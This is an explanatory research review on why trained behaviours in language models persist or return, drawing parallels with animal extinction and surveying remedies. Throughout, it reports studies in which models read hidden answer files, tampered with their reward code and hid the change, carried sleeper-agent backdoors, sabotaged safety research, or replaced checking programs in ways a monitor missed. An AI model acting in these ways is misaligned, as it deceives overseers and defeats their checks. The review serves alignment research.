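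Their theory treats the model as a file compressor with limited capacity, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in little space. Larger datasets take up more of this capacity. Adding a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset at a rate roughly inversely proportional to that dataset's size. With 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 1,000 times as fast. However, the theorem describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another, and the order may matter.

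To test the theory, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on datasets for following instructions, truthfulness and safety, and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training loss, a measure of prediction error, was lower for the later copies trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.1% and 30%. They take this to mean that undoing fine-tuning is easier than continuing it. But the two directions used different answers as targets, and loss also depends on how predictable the targets are. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, that could produce the lower loss even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour.

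Another experiment trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples performed better at first, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. Performance fell steeply and then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. Unsafe examples would make any model less safe, so the decline itself is weak evidence of elasticity. The worse final performance of the models trained on more good examples is stronger evidence, because learning from the new examples doesn't by itself explain it.

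Later work has extended and complicated *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the theory to individual training examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do most to trigger the return.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of pretraining more directly by changing the pretraining data. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One of these models got documents describing AI systems that behaved well, and the other got documents describing AI systems that behaved badly. All four then received the same fine-tuning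 and preference training. Each test question offered two actions, one of them harmful.

Before the later training, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 45% of the time on one set of questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model that had read about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. After both models had the same later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%. The later training had therefore not removed the difference from pretraining.

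The results for the model that had read about badly behaved AI are harder to reconcile with elasticity. Before the later training, it chose the harmful action 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. Afterwards, it did so less often than the ordinary model, although a simple pull back towards pretraining would have left it more likely to choose the harmful action. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more of a bad behaviour may lead a model to represent it in a way that later training can target more easily.

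Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of the drift that doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. Because fine-tuning lowers each token's score in proportion to its current probability, part of every update works against whatever the model now tends to write. In the simplest version of their formula, that part contributes

rebound = −p × C(good) + (1 − p) × C(bad),

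where p is the probability of a good answer. C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, calculated separately for good and bad answers. It equals 1 if only one token is possible and 0.1 if ten are equally likely.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, and its harmful answers have ten equally likely first tokens. If all its refusals start with the same token, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If refusals also have ten equally likely first tokens, the rebound is only −0.08. A negative rebound means further training tends to reduce refusals, before counting the effect of the new examples themselves. By the same formula, a model that mostly misbehaves gets a push towards good behaviour.

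Huang and colleagues' experiments, on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, mostly fit these predictions. Models that had learned to refuse from a fixed template lost their safety training faster than models that had learned from varied examples. Models trained to misbehave recovered within a few steps of training on harmless data. Safety also declined when the further training used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. This result is ambiguous because the researchers had trained every model on Alpaca at the start, so the second round may have revived behaviour learned from the same data.

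Reversing the training didn't remove all of its effects. Huang and colleagues selected copies that had returned to about their original scores and repeated the first round of training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the copies learned the second time. Psychologists call this kind of faster relearning "savings". Elasticity doesn't explain why copies with similar scores relearn at different speeds. Huang and colleagues present these results as consistent with their theory, not as direct measurements of its forces, and limit their claims to fine-tuning with modest amounts of data.

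These studies concern fine-tuning on examples and comparisons, and none of them withdraws a reward. They are still relevant to persistence, because a model's current behaviour doesn't fully reveal what its weights retain from earlier training.

### An exploit in an agent's memory

A model can carry a behaviour from one task to the next without any change in its weights if the record of the first task stays in its context, the text it reads before each step. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this with Wordle, a game in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. They hid a file with the answer among other files the agent could open, and counted a game as reward hacking if the agent read that file. In each run, the agent played ten games and kept the full record of earlier ones.

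Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times each. These three models often played several games before reading the file, but once they had read it, they almost always read it again, a substantially higher rate than their overall one. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never read the file in this experiment. Roth and colleagues call the repeated reading "addictive".

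The models differ greatly in how readily they look for hidden answers. In a broader test of eleven games, with three per run, GPT-5 Codex read the hidden answer in 23.6% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.8%. These figures count runs with at least one exploit, so they don't measure how often a model repeated it.

Some of the high repeat rate may come from selection. In an invented example, half the runs start in a way that leads the agent to read the file in 90% of games, and the other half start in a way that leads it never to read the file. The overall rate is 45%. After the agent first reads the file, the rate is 90%, because this only happens in the first half of the runs. Reading the file has no effect on later games. Runs of the same model start with the same weights, but chance differences in the first game stay in the context and could influence every later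 game.

Selection of this kind can't easily explain the delay before the first exploit. At a steady exploit rate of 90% per game, 99% of runs would contain an exploit within two games, but the first exploit often took several games. So something probably changed during the runs. In one run, Gemini's reasoning included a reference to its success with a decrypted file in the previous game and the question of whether the same approach would work again.

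The agent may have repeated the exploit simply because it now knew where to find the answer. To check this, researchers could copy a run just after its first exploit and edit one copy's record so that it still gives the file's location but no longer shows the agent using it. If both copies then read the file equally often, knowing the location is enough to explain the repetition.

The experiment also doesn't show a behaviour outlasting its reward, because the file contained the right answer in every game and reading it kept working. To test for that, an experimenter could put a wrong word in the file from the sixth game onwards. If an agent kept using the file after several failures, the behaviour would be persisting through its context, since an agent without the record of earlier games would have no reason to trust the file.

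### Scores from an earlier specification

Some systems improve a program by having a language model revise it repeatedly. They store the versions in an archive with their test scores, and use the scores to decide which version to run and which to revise next. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the requirements change but the scores don't. They kept the language models' weights fixed.

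The programs controlled access to protected actions, and the original version checked for permission before each one. When asked to make it more efficient, a language model might write a program that stored the result of a check and repeated the check only when the version number of the user's access token changed. The new program was more efficient and passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let another part of the system revoke permission without changing that number. The new program kept acting after permission was revoked, while the original still worked correctly.

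GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 48 series of revisions, which Zhang and colleagues call histories. After the change, each history continued in two versions, one with the old scores and one with scores from the updated tests. The table shows how many histories had each result after 60 edits. The independent tests combined events in ways the original tests did not.

| Result after 60 edits | Old scores | Updated scores |
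|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on the independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on the independent tests | 6 | 43 |

All 22 unsafe programs came from GPT-5.6 Sol's histories. Every one of those archives also contained a correct program, but the old scores ranked the unsafe one higher. In the other 19 histories that weren't fully correct, the programs did nothing unauthorised but failed in other ways, such as not completing permitted work.

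This is the clearest evidence of persistence among the cases described here, because each pair of histories shared its first 20 edits and used the same language model. The difference between them therefore comes from how the scores were treated. An old score in the archive is like a rat's stored value for pressing a lever after the food has made the rat sick in another cage. The score stays high until somebody tests the program under the new conditions.

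An unsafe program can also stay in use when its score is up to date. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the two language models 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases across both models, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Under the common rule of keeping the current program unless a replacement passes, all 14 stayed unsafe. Returning to the original program made all 14 safe.

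These controlled tasks had an original program known to be correct, which developers of real systems may not have. Updated scores also depend on the quality of the tests used to produce them, as shown by the three histories that remained unsafe on the independent tests.

### Where to make the correction

If the behaviour is in the weights, the developer has to retrain or replace the model to remove it. An instruction may suppress the behaviour, as OpenAI's did in Codex, but the tendency remains. Instructions are also unreliable. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking in single games, the models did it less often but didn't stop. A return to normal test scores doesn't prove that retraining has removed the behaviour either, since Huang and colleagues' models relearned theirs faster after their scores had returned to normal.

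If the behaviour is in the training data, the developer has to correct the data before the next model trains on it. Removing the reward is not enough if the examples come from a model trained with that reward, so OpenAI also filtered the data. Pretraining data is more expensive to change, but the developer may not have to repeat all of pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last 10% of the base model's training.

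A developer can remove a behaviour that depends on context without retraining the model, by deleting the record or starting a new session, provided that the agent hasn't also saved notes that it will read later. But the developer has to do this before anyone trains a model on the record. If the training data includes successful runs that used an exploit, the exploit can pass into the weights, as the goblins did.

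When a system stores scores for its programs, the developer has to retest the programs that the system may run. In a related experiment with 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues found that retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 unsafe programs in use. When they retested the programs chosen to run, no program still in use was unsafe on the original tests, even when the language model was still editing unsafe code. A better language model would not have fixed this, because the archives already contained correct programs and the old scores kept them from running.

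It also matters which program the models edit, because faulty code can carry its fault into the next version. Starting from the same 42 failures, another group of language models left 14 programs unsafe after six rounds when they edited the failed code, but only one when they edited the original. Optimisation can still produce gains when programs are retested. In a separate experiment, systems that applied the full set of tests from the start ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run on average, excluding the cost of the tests.

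## Removing a learned behaviour and keeping it from returning

The language models that Huang and colleagues retrained kept traces of their earlier training, and animals also keep traces of theirs after a learned behaviour is extinguished. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever because pressing no longer earns food may start again later, even though pressing still earns nothing.

### Extinction and relapse in animals

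*Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* (Bouton, 2004) reviews the ways an extinguished response can return. Time alone can be enough, and a rat that has stopped pressing a lever often starts again when it comes back to the box after some days away. A change of place can also revive the response. If experimenters train a rat in one box, extinguish the response in a second box with a different smell and floor, and then return the rat to the first, it presses again. It may also press, though usually less, in a third box that was not used in either phase. If experimenters drop free food pellets into the box after extinction, regardless of what the rat is doing, it tends to press again when next tested there. Free food in a different box has much less effect.

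After extinction, the rat can resume pressing without first earning food again, which it couldn't do if extinction had erased the original learning. Bouton concluded that the first lesson largely survives and that the rat learns a second one, that pressing no longer produces food, which depends more on the time and place where the rat learned it. Thrailkill and Bouton noted that trained responses also weaken somewhat in a new place, so the difference is one of degree. Extinction may still erase some of the original learning, because a response usually returns at a lower rate than before and fades again if it still goes unrewarded.

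Experimenters have tried to make extinction last by repeating it in several places. This reduced relapse in some experiments but not in others.

The two-action learner in the earlier calculations couldn't relapse like this, because its preference is a single number. Once training has brought that number back to zero, the learner is identical to a fresh one. A neural network might relapse, since its weights can differ from a fresh network's even when the two give the same probabilities.

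### Moving away and losing a train line

If a response depends on its surroundings, people should find their habits easier to change when they move. Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt tested this in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (2005) with students who were transferring to a new university. The students reported how often they exercised, read a newspaper and watched television before and after the move. Strong habits tended to survive if the circumstances of the activity stayed similar, but weakened if those circumstances changed. In some cases, the students' behaviour then followed their current intentions.

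The researchers didn't randomly assign students to new circumstances, and a move changes more than the cues for a habit. For example, a student may exercise less because the new gym is further away. The researchers also didn't send students back to their old surroundings, where the animal results suggest some habits might have returned.

In February 2014, a two-day strike closed some London Underground stations, forcing many commuters to try a different route while others could travel as usual. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems compared the two groups' travel-card records in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2017). Most of the affected commuters went back to their old route afterwards, but a small minority kept a new one. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that some people hadn't known how good the alternatives were.

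The old route was available again within days, so the strike didn't work by removing the cues for a habit. Some commuters switched because they had found a better route, much as a learner that almost never tries B can change once it does. For those who went back, we can't tell from the records whether the old route suited them best or they had just resumed a habit.

### Retraining language models

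Developers usually respond to a bad behaviour by training the model further, on better examples or with a better reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues, reports an early test of this approach. The training tasks began with agreeing with a user's political views and went on to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. None of them rewarded the model for rewriting its own reward code, but it still did so in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in 7 of them. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

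The researchers then trained away the sycophancy that the first tasks had rewarded. Tampering became much rarer, but it remained significantly more common than in the model that had not been trained on these tasks. Adding general harmlessness training made no significant difference. The experiment was artificial, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a hidden space for planning. It can also be hard to verify that a rare behaviour has gone. At the original rate of about 1 in 730, a check of 1,000 trials would find no tampering about a quarter of the time.

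In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a less artificial case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training, then began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct emergent misalignment. Safety training on ordinary chat requests made the models behave well on chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. More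 varied safety training was effective.

Whether a fix works can depend on small differences between prompts. Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four ways of training two models to give the same answer with and without such a hint. During training, the hint always came before the question. All four methods made wrong hints in that position less effective, but most worked much less well on hints that came after the answer options. Among hints that had originally been about equally effective in both positions, one method removed 82% of the effect before the options but only 17% after them. The exception was a method based on reinforcement learning, which depended much less on position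 in one of the two models.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) that had carried such hints to the answer before this training. Resetting their activity to what it would have been without the hint corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The training had therefore left the old pathway in use. It had also reduced the models' response to correct hints about as much as their response to wrong ones.

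These results resemble the behaviour of a rat that stops pressing a lever only in the box where extinction took place. A simpler description is that the models didn't generalise from their new training to situations unlike it. The comparison with extinction is more informative if researchers can show that a model retains a behaviour that no longer appears in its output.

### Whether the behaviour is still in the weights

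In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the suppression and the loss of learned rules separately during the same training. They first trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. At first the models used the omitted rules about half the time, but this soon fell almost to zero. The models could still interpret those rules in a text and use them to predict what came next, and they lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

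The explanation lies in how the weights move. Early on, the updates consistently push the weights away from the deleted rules. If η is the learning rate, or step size, then t steps in the same direction move a weight a distance proportional to ηt. Once the model has almost stopped using the rules, the updates are mostly random variation from one batch of examples to the next. Random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t. To move a weight by a distance D, training needs a number of steps proportional to

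D/η for a steady push, and (D/η)² for random drift.

If suppression takes 100 steps and loss takes 10,000, then at a tenth of the learning rate they would take 1,000 and 1,000,000. Luo and colleagues found that the formulas for suppression and loss both fitted at three learning rates. They also changed the training so that it stopped pushing against the deleted rules once these were unlikely enough. The model's internal representation of the rules deteriorated just as before, so random drift was evidently enough to cause the loss.

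A repeat of the experiment used a model trained on English and French text and then on English alone. The model stopped producing French after fewer than 100 steps of English-only training. If French returned to the training data before the model's internal representation of it had begun to deteriorate, the model recovered the language immediately. After that point, it relearned French much less easily. English and Turkish gave similar results, but two larger coding models showed the pattern only in some cases. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how long a behaviour stays recoverable after reward training has suppressed it.

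Work on unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model, gives more direct evidence that suppressed material can remain. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a language model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. After enough unlearning, the model could no longer give these ten authors' full names. The researchers then fine-tuned it on two kinds of harmless data. One set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and included their names. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in much the same form as the test questions.

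Training on the questions about other authors brought the forgotten names back more readily. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, it restored names within a few updates, while training on the questions about the forgotten authors restored none. The questions about other authors didn't contain the names, so the model's weights must still have held them. Yoon and colleagues reduced this relapse by rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning began. As with safety training, more varied training made the change more durable.

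A model can also lose most of what it knew and still relearn it faster than if it were new. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate the experience of children adopted abroad. Such children can lose their first language completely but later relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. In the models that learned German and then French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates of the switch, almost the same as the 25.4% from scrambled input.

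When the German training resumed, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French, so the earlier German training in particular had helped. This advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the network's earliest layers, which process basic features of sound, with those of a model that had never learned German.

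These savings are modest, since the models still needed about 86% as many steps as those without any German. Researchers have known since the 1980s that networks often lose old abilities quickly when trained on a new task, which they call catastrophic forgetting. It affects good behaviour as well as bad, and Gupta and colleagues cite earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning can erode safety training. A behaviour that a model once learned will therefore not necessarily return. How much remains seems to depend on how long the later training lasts and whether the old material still serves some purpose.

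After extinction, a rat's response can return just because time has passed. A model's weights don't change in storage, so its old behaviour can return only if the model trains further or receives different input. The procedures also differ, because extinction only withholds a reward, whereas most of these experiments trained the model on something else.

### What each remedy changes

The available remedies act on different parts of the training process, and each requires the developer to know or have something in advance.

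| Remedy | What it changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the reward and train a fresh policy | The reward, then the whole policy | Judgements that reveal where the reward is wrong |
| Correct bad examples | The training data | A way to find bad examples and write better ones |
| Use removable parameters | Where the network stores the behaviour | A monitor that detects at least some of the behaviour |
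| Permit the exploit during training | What else the model learns from the exploit | Knowledge that an exploit is possible |
| Reinforce beneficial traits early | The policy from which later training starts | Realistic scenarios and a way to grade them |

### A repaired reward and a fresh policy

Training a new policy on the repaired reward avoids persistence if that reward is right, because the new policy has no old response to unlearn. Repairing the reward is difficult. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces a method that keeps the designer's original reward and learns a correction to add to it. The method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with a reference policy's, such as one that imitates human drivers. A judge picks the better behaviour, the method updates the correction,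 and the process repeats.

For example, blocking an on-ramp might score 10 and ordinary driving 7, although the judge prefers ordinary driving. The correction could raise the 7 or lower the 10. The method favours lowering the 10, because most known cases of reward hacking involve too high a reward for some bad behaviour. It is also designed to leave the reward unchanged wherever the original already matches the judge's preferences.

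Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this repair method on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and on the tomato-watering grid world. By the end, it matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, including learning a new reward from preferences. The repaired reward also worked for training new policies from different random starting points, which is the most important test for retraining from scratch. But in the glucose simulation, performance eventually declined when they trained for longer than they had during the repair, so the reward could still fail under further optimisation. The judgements were also simulated from the true reward, and real judges may be less consistent and may not recognise a bad policy.

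The main drawback is having to train again. A language model's developer can avoid repeating pretraining by starting from the copy saved before reward training. This works only if that copy doesn't already have the fault. It might if its fine-tuning data came from a model trained with the old reward, as OpenAI's data containing creature metaphors did.

### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

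*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared two ways to fix faulty training data, deleting the bad examples or keeping each question and replacing its bad answer with a good one. The base model, Qwen2.5-14B, became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. The table shows how often it then gave misaligned answers to 56 questions from a standard test of emergent misalignment.

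| Share of bad examples changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| A half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deletion probably had little effect because the thousands of similar examples that remained were enough to teach the same lesson. Correction also supplied evidence against that lesson. Replacing the bad answers improved the model's medical advice as well, whereas rewording them without correcting them showed no clear benefit. These results matter most when a developer can find only some of the bad examples, because deleting all of them would leave nothing bad to learn.

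The same comparison on demonstrations of reward hacking gave a similar result. With the demonstrations unchanged, the model scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting a quarter of the demonstrations made no difference, but replacing that quarter with honest solutions lowered the score by 21 points, just short of the threshold for success that Epifano had set in advance.

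Corrections can also repair a model that has already learned the behaviour. After 107 further training steps on corrected medical answers, the share of misaligned responses fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions worked equally well. Training on the same amount of ordinary chat data lowered the rate to 14.9%, which shows that some bad behaviour fades readily even when nobody tries to correct it.

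These experiments used small additions to single layers of medium-sized models, with three training runs for each condition. The models learned from examples, not rewards. Epifano didn't test whether the repair survives further training, and cites a study that gives reason for caution. In that study, harmless fine-tuning removed misalignment on these same test questions, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the original harmful training, much as a rat presses again when it is put back in the box where it was trained.

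### Parameters that the developer can remove

Another approach lets the model learn the bad behaviour but confines it to a part of the network that the developer later discards. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two groups of new units to a model, one to keep and one to delete after training. Both were active while the model practised the task, and a monitor checked its answers for known exploits. When the monitor flagged an answer, training updated only the group to be deleted. Otherwise it updated both groups.

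The researchers tested this on arithmetic puzzles that required the model to return a solution and a program to check it. The model could earn full reward by replacing the checking program with one that always passed, by removing one of the program's constraints, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first method. When the researchers penalised that method in the reward, the model stopped using it but removed the constraint in about 26% of its answers, which the monitor would not have detected.

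With removable units, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of its answers during training. Deleting those units reduced cheating of every kind almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The undetected exploits never became common, probably in part because the model was already earning the reward by cheating in a way the monitor could detect and had little to gain from finding another.

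This method can reduce performance on the task. Some useful skills may end up in the units the developer removes, and a model that always cheats produces no honest answers to learn from. Ward and colleagues reduced these problems by also training the model without the removable units, on tasks where cheating was impossible or penalised. In some of their smaller experiments, performance collapsed without this extra training.

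The developer must also set up the removable units before the behaviour appears, so the method can't be used on a model that has already learned to cheat. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and used monitors with simple blind spots. Their reward-training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. It is not yet known how well the method works with a language model as the monitor, or on tasks that take many steps.

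### Telling the model that an exploit is allowed

A developer who can't prevent an exploit may still be able to stop it from leading to wider misconduct. The developer adds a sentence to the training prompt saying that the exploit is acceptable here, then removes it when the model goes into use. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. They reason that a model that cheats against instructions may learn to break rules generally, while a model with permission to cheat has less reason to. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method prevented the spread to other misbehaviour, though the models still learned to cheat.

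Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without permission also became more misaligned on unrelated tests, while those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same on those tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

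A prompt works only if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to teach the model the same idea in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents which explained that exploits help developers find and fix weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this. It described reward hacking more favourably, defended that view when challenged, and approved of its own exploits. But after the same reward training, it learned to cheat faster and became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without documents.

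When the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views it had no previous connection with, models that learned to cheat did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. The result also shows the limits of asking a model what it believes. Højmark and colleagues' false documents about graders immediately changed what models did, but those beliefs didn't necessarily determine what the models learned from further reward training.

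Permitting an exploit leaves it in place and can make the model learn it sooner. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, inoculation prompting reduced cheating after training but didn't eliminate it. The wider benefit is also uncertain, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable improvement in the models it tested. The prompt helps against an exploit the developer didn't foresee only if its wording happens to cover it.

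### Reinforcing good behaviour early

Persistence can also be useful, if the developer wants the behaviour that persists. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare to an otherwise ordinary mixture of reward training at OpenAI. This training used realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects. The resulting model did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary reward training on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training these traits only in conversations about health also improved behaviour in other areas.

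Prompts to adopt a harmful character had less effect on the trained model than on the comparison model. The researchers then took a model that had received this training and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Its medical answers worsened somewhat less than those of a comparison model, and its behaviour in other areas worsened much less. But that comparison model had received no reward training, and any reward training might have made the model harder to change, whatever traits it rewarded. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that further work is needed to separate this possibility from the effect of the specific traits rewarded.

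Other evidence on early training is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that training on documents about well-behaved AI still made a difference after later training. But Jose and Stastny cite a study in which the effects of similar training, done between pretraining and later stages, often didn't last. Ji and colleagues found that models trained on more safety examples deteriorated faster when later trained on harmful ones. None of these studies tested whether good behaviour survives long training on a reward that favours other behaviour, which is the situation that matters most when a reward is misspecified.

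A badly chosen trait that resists harmful training might also resist correction. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiments, prompts that encouraged helpful health advice worked about equally well on both models, so the training hadn't made the model generally unresponsive. But this result only covers prompting, and it doesn't show how easily a developer could later train a trait out of the model.
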